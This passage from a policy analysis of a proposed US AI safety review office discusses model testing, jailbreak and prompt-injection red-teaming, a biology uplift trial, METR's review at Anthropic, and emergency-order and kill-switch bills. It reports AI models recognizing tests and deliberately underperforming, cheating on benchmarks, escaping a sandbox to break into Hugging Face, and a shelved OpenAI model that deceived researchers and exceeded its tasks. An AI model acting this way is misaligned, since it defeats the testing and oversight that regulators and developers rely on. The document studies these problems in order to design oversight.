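|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests worded to get around refusals; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks | No result published |
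| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models | No result published |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | Refused most openly malicious cyber questions but no exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack; best US models averaged 28.5 | Did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks |

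Such tests are fast enough for either time limit that Washington has considered, the 90 days in the Senate bill or the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out only a week after that model's release.

An average score can obscure the occasional complete success that matters to an attacker. Kimi K3 usually stalled about halfway through the simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, but it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). On a real network, early failures might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting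 off alarms, so the two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

The score also depends on how the testers set up the model, and a tester who doesn't look for the best setup will underestimate it. Two reports from the same month give GLM-5.2 scores of 21.4 and 24 percent on ExploitBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that the model did 5 to 10 percent worse on mathematics without a prompt that its developer had supplied.

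This is a problem for the Senate bill's test, because the developer would run it and choose the setup. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but like an eight-month-old model on CAISI's own suite, which included unpublished tasks. DeepSeek wanted its model to look capable, but a developer facing a possible prohibition would want its model to look harmless. The office should therefore run some of the tests itself, on tasks the developer has never seen.

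### Testing the safeguards

Testers first switch off as many safeguards as they can, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They then switch the safeguards back on and try to get around them, often with a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The 94 percent result in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came from a single well-known jailbreak.

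The choice of requests can determine the result of a safeguard test. The center asked GLM-5.2 to answer 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them even with a jailbreak. But when testers gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. An office that used only the 30 questions would have thought the safeguards were fairly good.

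Even a perfect score on 30 questions would prove little. A model that answers 9.5 percent of the requests it should refuse still has about a 5 percent chance of refusing 30 in a row (0.905^30). The calculation assumes the questions are a fair sample of what attackers will ask, but attackers look for wording that gets an answer.

Red-teaming imitates this search. The center tested whether instructions hidden in emails and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an assistant. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. Against an automated system that kept adapting its attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. Red-teaming is good at proving that a weakness exists, but when testers find nothing, the result mostly reflects how hard they tried. An office should therefore require developers to report how many testers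 they used, their expertise, the hours they worked and their access to the model.

Safeguard tests also provide little evidence of how useful an answer is. The center's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the details are correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could score as badly as one that gave instructions that work.

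### Does the model help a novice?

The most direct way to measure risk above the Senate bill's baseline is a trial that compares people with and without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests.

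For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

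Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group took about six days less. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis after few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

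The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both predictions were far too high, which is a good reason to run such trials instead of relying on expert opinion. But with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

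The trial doesn't show how much AI could help a determined attacker. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. An attacker might have more training and use the models better, but would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the researchers supplied. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models they tested are also now more than a year old.

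### How large a trial would the office need?

A larger trial would give a clearer answer. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each group needs about 435 people.

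| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group | Eight-week rounds in a laboratory for 153 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 6 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 | 2 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 | 1 |

A trial the size of Hong's can thus reliably detect an increase in the success rate from 5 to 20 percent, but not from 5 to 10 percent. Yet the smaller increase might matter a great deal, because it would mean 50 more successes if 1,000 people tried to make a weapon.

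Six rounds in one laboratory would take 48 weeks. Six laboratories working in parallel would still need eight weeks, which is too long to fit into 30 days. In a 90-day review, that would leave about a month for analysis, provided that the participants, equipment and protocol were ready on the first day.

The Senate bill avoids part of the problem because the developer runs its tests before it files the notice. But the developer would then have to either hold back a finished model for at least two months or test an earlier version. The product changed even during Hong's trial, since participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through.

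The office could save time by comparing how many people reach the intermediate steps. More people get that far, so the trial would usually need fewer participants, but partial progress is only a surrogate endpoint and might never lead to a weapon. The office could also run large trials continuously on models already in use to learn which quick tests best predict real help to novices. A new model that scored about the same on those tests as one from an earlier trial would not need its own trial. This shortcut would be least reliable for a model much better than its predecessors, which the office would most need to understand.

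### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some models had written in their reasoning that a task looked like a test. In some experiments, models deliberately did badly when they had reason to believe that a high score would lead to restrictions. The experiments were often contrived, so they don't show how common this behavior is, but they make a low score on a test of dangerous abilities less reassuring.

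Models can also cheat to raise their scores, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Training can also distort results less visibly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a developer's training may simply have taught its models to game alignment benchmarks.

To check whether a model held back on a test, testers can compare its behavior there with records of its ordinary use, or train it briefly on the task to see whether its score jumps suspiciously. Neither check is conclusive. If there are signs that the model held back, the office should treat its score as a minimum estimate of its ability.

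### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine all the kinds of tests above with facts about monitoring and security. Anthropic wrote something similar in 2025, arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. The nonprofit evaluator METR checked the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

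Such a document shows a reviewer which assumptions to challenge. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a later Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, didn't adequately support its own conclusion. The report cited a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, but METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

How much a reviewer can find depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's written report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it didn't ask for any redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access".

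METR used its new access to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They received data including training methods, computing power and benchmark scores for internal models, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they still lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models.

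They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

These figures show the danger of basing a legal decision on one number. In August Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up from AI was still less than twofold. In an unpublished version of its report, Anthropic was less certain, and METR calculated from that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). If a law had set the limit at 2, the company would have stayed under it by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's *Review of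 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. A federal office with the right to see confidential evidence could base its decision on the full record, even if the public saw only part of it. But METR's review took eleven weeks to cover one question at one company, so a review as deep would barely fit into 90 days.

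### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). The model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

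This is good evidence that tests can find problems serious enough to make a developer give up a planned product, but weaker evidence that developers can be left to judge their own results. OpenAI set its own standard for release, and a competitor with the same findings might have released the model. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell.

The proposed AI Safety Review Office would have had little basis for making the same decision, because a model that lies to its testers or exceeds its instructions doesn't necessarily increase the CBRN and cyber risks that the office would review.

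### Is testing too immature for a verdict?

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge it. By this reasoning, an office that permitted or prohibited models today would be basing its decisions on guesses.

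Cotra's argument is strong for loss of control, which is her subject, but much weaker for cyber risks, because testers can see whether a model has built a working attack. Biology falls between the two, because a trial can measure whether novices succeed at a laboratory task, but only slowly and with a harmless substitute. Cotra also expects that the industry will eventually need common standards with uniform enforcement, so she objects mainly to the order of the steps.

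Waiting for better science is risky because developers keep releasing models in the meantime. An office that can't measure a risk precisely can still find out whether skilled testers get past the safeguards. Congress can also decide who has the burden of proof when the evidence is uncertain, and Hong's trial shows how much this matters. Suppose the law prohibited any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial's confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, includes both a doubling and no effect, so the models would pass if the government had to prove a doubling but fail if the developers had to rule one out.

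The Senate bill's phrase "insufficiently mitigated" leaves open who bears the burden of proof. That burden should depend on what the model can do. If developers bore all of it, proving that even a fairly weak model was harmless might require a trial with hundreds of people. Putting it all on the government would reward developers for producing little evidence.

### A defensible decision rule

The office would begin with quick tests of the model's abilities, using tasks the developer hadn't seen and with the model's safeguards off. It would publish in advance the score it considers worrying, perhaps based on models already on the market. If the upper end of the model's margin of error fell below that score, the developer could release the model unless the office had other specific evidence of danger. The office couldn't rely on a low score if there were signs that the model had recognized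 the test or held back.

If a model scored higher, or its score was unusable, the developer would have to show that the model had safeguards that worked. The office would announce beforehand how much testing its red team would do, say 500 hours by ten specialists, and what would count as a failure, such as a repeatable method of getting detailed help with a pathogen. If the team found a failure, the office would prohibit the model until the developer fixed it. If the team found none, the developer could release the model and monitor its use. For a model with downloadable weights, the office would give no credit for safeguards that a user could remove.

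Sometimes the evidence would conflict, for example if the red team got dangerous-looking answers but experts disagreed about whether they would work. The office could then allow a release to vetted customers for a fixed period while it ran a longer trial, and it would have to make a final decision by the end of that period. This would cost the developer less than a ban and expose the public to less risk than a full release.

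The rule for loss of control should be more modest until the methods improve. No developer can prove that a model will never deceive anyone, so the office shouldn't demand such proof. It could require the developer to disclose behavior like GPT-6.1 Astra's and to show that its monitoring would catch that behavior once the model is in use. If the model had repeatedly evaded that monitoring in tests, the office would have grounds to prohibit the model.

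Someone outside the office should also check the tests. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the classified standard for cyber ability and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances act as assessors. An AI office could use the same centers. The office would have to keep its test questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them, but cleared outsiders could look for errors that would otherwise affect every developer.

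Finally, the office could learn from its prohibitions by retesting the prohibited models some months later. If models on the market by then had the same abilities and similar safeguards, and had caused no serious harm, the office's standard was probably too strict.

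## What powers would the office need?

An office that can prohibit a release also needs the power to see the developer's evidence, test the model, and act if the model proves dangerous after release. The 2024 Senate bill would let an office prohibit a release but is weak on almost everything else. Two House bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials stop a model in an emergency but give them little control over ordinary releases.

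### Finding out what a developer knows

The mildest power is to demand information. The Senate bill lets the Under Secretary request any "additional materials" needed for a review, but a review can begin only after the developer files a notice. At other times, the office would have to rely on developers' routine reports about red-teaming and cybersecurity. Subpoena power would let it issue legally binding demands for documents or testimony whenever it had reason to worry. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security that power.

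Direct testing lets officials check a developer's results for themselves. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make developers hand over model weights on request, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act leaves testing to private verifiers. The word "materials" in the Senate bill might not cover the model itself, so Congress should state explicitly that the office may test the model with its safeguards on and off, and may briefly retrain it.

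Inspectors can check what no test of the model reveals, such as whether a sandbox is sealed or who can copy the weights. The Senate bill would let the office create ways to verify that developers follow its cybersecurity standards. The Kill Switch Act mentions on-site inspection only as a way to confirm that a company has obeyed an order. Neither provision would clearly have let an inspector examine OpenAI's sandbox in May 2026, when models first escaped from it.

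Incident reports alert the office to failures that happen after a review, or in models that never get one. The FRONTIER Act would require them within 72 hours and the Kill Switch Act within 15 days, while the Senate bill doesn't require them. A report made after 15 days may help officials prevent the next incident, but would be too late to stop one like the three-day break-in at Hugging Face.

### Conditions and corrections

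An office could also allow a release on conditions, such as selling only to vetted customers, keeping the weights private or monitoring certain kinds of requests. The Senate bill doesn't offer this option. A developer could promise such limits to avoid a prohibition, but no clause in the bill would make the promise binding.

An order to correct a fault is more forceful because it can apply to a model already in use. Under the Senate bill, the office could get a fault corrected only by prohibiting the model and waiting for the developer to request a re-review. Every review must begin with a notice or request from the developer, so the office seems to have no way to reopen a case after release, even if someone published a reliable jailbreak six months after it cleared the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of the largest developers at any time, but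 could make them fix what it found only in an emergency.

| Power | 2024 Senate bill | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Materials needed for a review | Private assessments and the evidence behind them | Subpoenas for documents and testimony |
| Test the model | Unclear | Through private verifiers | No |
| Inspect the developer | Possibly, for cybersecurity | Through private verifiers | On site, after an order |
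| Require incident reports | No | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Impose conditions | No | In an emergency | After an incident |
| Order corrections | Only by prohibiting the model | In an emergency | After an incident |
| Hold or prohibit a release | Prohibit, after a review | In an emergency | No |
| Shut down a model in use | No clear power | In an emergency | After an incident |

### What if the office misses its deadline?

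A hold bars a developer from releasing a model while the office examines it. If the hold has a time limit, Congress must also decide what happens when the office doesn't reach a decision in time. Existing laws on chemicals, foreign investment and cars differ widely on this.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could start 90 days later unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. In 2016 Congress reversed this default, much as it had for drugs in 1962, so a company now has to wait until the EPA makes a formal finding about the chemical's risk.

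The EPA has seldom made that finding on time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically met the 90-day limit less than 10 percent of the time. It completed 1,163 reviews in that period, and between 53 and 90 percent of them took at least 181 days, according to National Law Review. The EPA mainly blamed a staff shortage. The auditors also faulted the agency for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep staff.

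Similar delays would hurt AI developers more than chemical companies. A new solvent probably loses little value during a six-month delay, but competitors may overtake a frontier model in that time.

CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments, has 45 days to review a deal, another 45 to investigate it and, in extraordinary circumstances, 15 more. The President then has 15 days to decide whether to block it. If time runs short, the companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again, which restarts the clock. Companies can complete many deals without clearance, but the President may later force them to undo the purchase.

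CFIUS uses this time to negotiate conditions. It might approve a purchase on the condition that only American citizens handle sensitive data and an outside monitor checks compliance. An AI office could similarly negotiate limits on customers or on the release of weights.

The conditions attached to an approval can go beyond the risk that justified the review. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on national security grounds in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, under an agreement that gave the government a "golden share" and a veto over decisions such as moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Congress could avoid this by limiting an AI office to conditions that reduce a risk named in the statute.

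Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some vehicles, investigates complaints and can order a recall. An understaffed agency therefore doesn't delay new cars, though it may miss dangerous ones. Self-certification works fairly well because the standards are detailed and owners can take a defective car back to a dealer. Frontier models have no comparable standards yet, and developers can't recall published weights.

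If a hold expires without a decision, the default should therefore depend on whether the office could still correct a mistake. The developer of a hosted model could go ahead, provided that the office had the power to restrict the model later. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should have to wait for the office's decision. In both cases, the office could extend the hold once, perhaps by 30 days, if it gave written reasons.

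Developers of open models could fairly object that an understaffed office might keep them waiting as long as the EPA has kept chemical companies. Congress could let developers ask a court to order the office to decide by a fixed date. The court would only have to judge whether the office had taken too long, not whether the model was safe.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so one could have applied to the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. An order could also be narrow, barring one group of customers or applying only while a particular safeguard was missing.

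The Secretary would have to explain the facts and reasons in writing. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, it would have to apply them before making a full finding. But the word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition could cover the risk that a model might contribute to a disaster in five years, because that risk exists today. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be likely to happen soon.

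The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determined in writing that there was no time. The order would take effect on delivery.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after the order | March 11 |
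| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the application | April 10 |
| Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses | April 14 |
| Provisional order lapses if no final order replaces it | 45 days after delivery | April 15 |
| Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue | July 13 |

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the current facts.

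At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. If the Secretary failed to decide on the developer's application, no final order could follow, the provisional one would lapse, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. Lifting the restrictions by default is sensible because the order may have been issued without a hearing.

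The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer couldn't challenge a provisional order there until a final order followed. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence was good enough.

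In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the June export-control letter didn't specify the danger and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The company still supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The FRONTIER Act would address much of this complaint. Even a provisional order would have to describe the dangerous circumstances, state the conditions for lifting it and explain any possible fix. The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. However, the restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so the government could have imposed them with a single provisional order. Unless it raised a constitutional claim, the customer that sued on June 23 would have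 had to wait for a final order before suing, and none would have been issued.

The act would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block a restriction imposed for that reason in any other way. But officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason. If the Commerce Department said a new export-control letter was meant to keep technology away from a foreign military, a judge would have to decide whether the real reason was fear of a catastrophe.

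An emergency order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

### The kill-switch bill

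Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, could order them to do so. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

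The bill would initially cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. These would matter if a hospital or a power company depended on the model.

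Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

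Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident before acting, even if testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on such a finding at once. The definition of loss of control, however, is so broad that it might include a customer-service system that started giving refunds to improve its ratings. The department's response would have to be proportionate, so it couldn't lawfully shut down a whole model over the refunds.

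The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing". In August, Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) cited hacks by rogue AI agents as a reason to pass the bill this year. It might not have covered the best-known of these hacks, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment. The drafters could hardly have foreseen this problem, since the draft is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI connected its models to the attack. Congress could fix it by exempting only tests that stay contained.

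A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The department would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a final order, so a judge might see the case weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. But the orders would have no expiry date, and a company that lost in court would have to rely on the department to lift the restriction. A better law would combine the FRONTIER Act's written reasons and expiry dates with early access to a court.

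Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law referred to the act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to that section, so if a model escaped control and threatened a disaster, its developer could argue in court that only Commerce had the power to stop it.

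### Are the penalties large enough?

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, or about $137 million a day. The proposed fines look small by comparison.

| Violation | Maximum fine per day | Share of OpenAI's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any rule in the 2024 Senate bill | $1 million | 0.7% |
| Breaking the FRONTIER Act's reporting or verification rules | $1 million per violation | 0.7% |
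| Breaking most rules in the Kill Switch Act | $2 million | 1.5% |
| Disobeying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $10 million per violation | 7.3% |
| Disobeying a Kill Switch Act order | $20 million | 14.6% |

Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 2 percent, or about $2.7 million a day. If running the model cost less than $1.7 million a day, the company could break the Senate bill's rules, pay the maximum fine and still make money. The same fine would quickly ruin a startup that takes in $20 million a year, or about $55,000 a day.

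Penalties with a low cap can matter little to a large company. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, then the maximum penalty and about two hours' worth of its revenue, for failing to report a deadly ignition-switch defect on time.

A fine based on revenue would suit companies of different sizes better. The European Union's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent would be about $1.5 billion, which is more than the Senate bill's maximum daily fine would add up to over four years.

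Court orders may deter large developers more than fines do, because a judge can keep raising the penalty for a company that disobeys. The Senate bill lets the Attorney General seek "appropriate relief" in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, once the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an emergency order or is about to, the court must require compliance, without the usual proof that the violation would cause irreparable harm.

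The Senate bill's prison term of up to ten years probably deters executives more than its fines do, but it applies only to knowingly deploying a prohibited model. A developer that released a model without telling the office would avoid the review, and therefore the prohibition. The developer would face fines and perhaps a lawsuit, but no one would go to prison under the bill.

This gives developers a reason not to file if they expect to fail the review. Lying to the office would be riskier than not filing, because knowingly giving an agency false information is already a crime under a general federal law. Congress could remove the incentive by making it a crime to knowingly release a covered model without notice.

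The bill is also unclear about who would go to prison. "Any person" who deploys a prohibited model could mean the engineer who carries out the release or the chief executive who approves it. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for violating an emergency order, also up to ten years, expressly covers anyone who willfully "directs, induces, or procures" the violation, so an executive couldn't escape it by having someone else carry out the release.

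## Where should the office sit, and what would the courts allow?

Most of the bills would put the office in the Commerce Department, but it could also sit in the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a new independent commission. The choice affects the office's independence less than it once would have, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the President may dismiss the leaders of a regulatory commission for any reason. Congress would therefore have to protect the office's findings by means other than limits on firing its leaders.

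### Four possible homes

The Commerce Department already has CAISI, the testing center that has agreements with leading AI developers, so an office there could start work soonest. But the department exists largely to promote American business. Through Commerce, the government also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and a decision that slowed AI development could lower the value of those shares.

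The Department of Energy's national laboratories employ people who design nuclear weapons and can work with classified details about them, expertise and access that no AI developer can match. But the department also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power. It now builds supercomputers with AI companies and has offered federal land for their data centers, so it would be reviewing its partners' models.

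Homeland Security, the department selected in the AI Kill Switch Act, includes the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA works with hospitals, utilities and other likely targets, and might be the first to notice an attack carried out with a model. But it relies heavily on companies to report break-ins voluntarily, and AI developers might tell it less if it could also shut down their products.

An independent commission of five members from both parties would make it harder for one official to clear a friend's model or block a critic's. It would also take the longest to set up, since the Senate would have to confirm several members before the commission could decide anything. The main legal advantage of such commissions was that the President couldn't fire their members over a policy disagreement, and that protection has mostly disappeared.

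The office's experts don't all have to work in the department that houses it. The 2024 Senate bill would have required eight agencies to lend staff to such an office, and Congress could also have the Energy Department's laboratories run the weapons tests for an office in the Commerce Department. Placing the office in Commerce and the tests in Energy's laboratories is probably the best of these arrangements, provided the office has no part in promoting trade. CAISI's duty to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation, for example, should go to another part of Commerce.

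### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department's experience shows how easily such a separation can end if no statute requires it. In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service by internal order. The agency leased offshore tracts to oil companies, oversaw rig safety, and collected the government's share of the proceeds. By 2010 it was bringing in about $13 billion a year, roughly 95 percent of the department's revenue. Its rig inspectors therefore worked for an agency whose collections rose with drilling.

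In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions," according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). One new bureau would handle leasing, another would handle safety, and a separate office would handle revenue. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that Interior's own reviews and a presidential commission also called for separating safety from lease sales.

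On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum put offshore leasing and safety back together in a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves revenue collection separate and keeps the safety rules adopted since the Deepwater Horizon spill. It argues that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that the disaster resulted mainly from companies' operational failures.

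The savings may be real, but the second argument is weak. A safety regulator's job is to catch companies' failures, so blaming the companies doesn't show that the old agency was well designed. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could harm safety. Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the federal response to the spill, told E&E News that in a combined agency "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm." Major blowouts are rare, so it may take years to tell whether she is right.

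If Congress wants an AI office kept apart from trade promotion, it should write the separation into law. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission by statute, and the regulatory half is still a separate agency more than fifty years later. When Salazar split the Minerals Management Service, he did it by order, and a successor undid much of his work with a four-page order.

### Who can fire the regulator?

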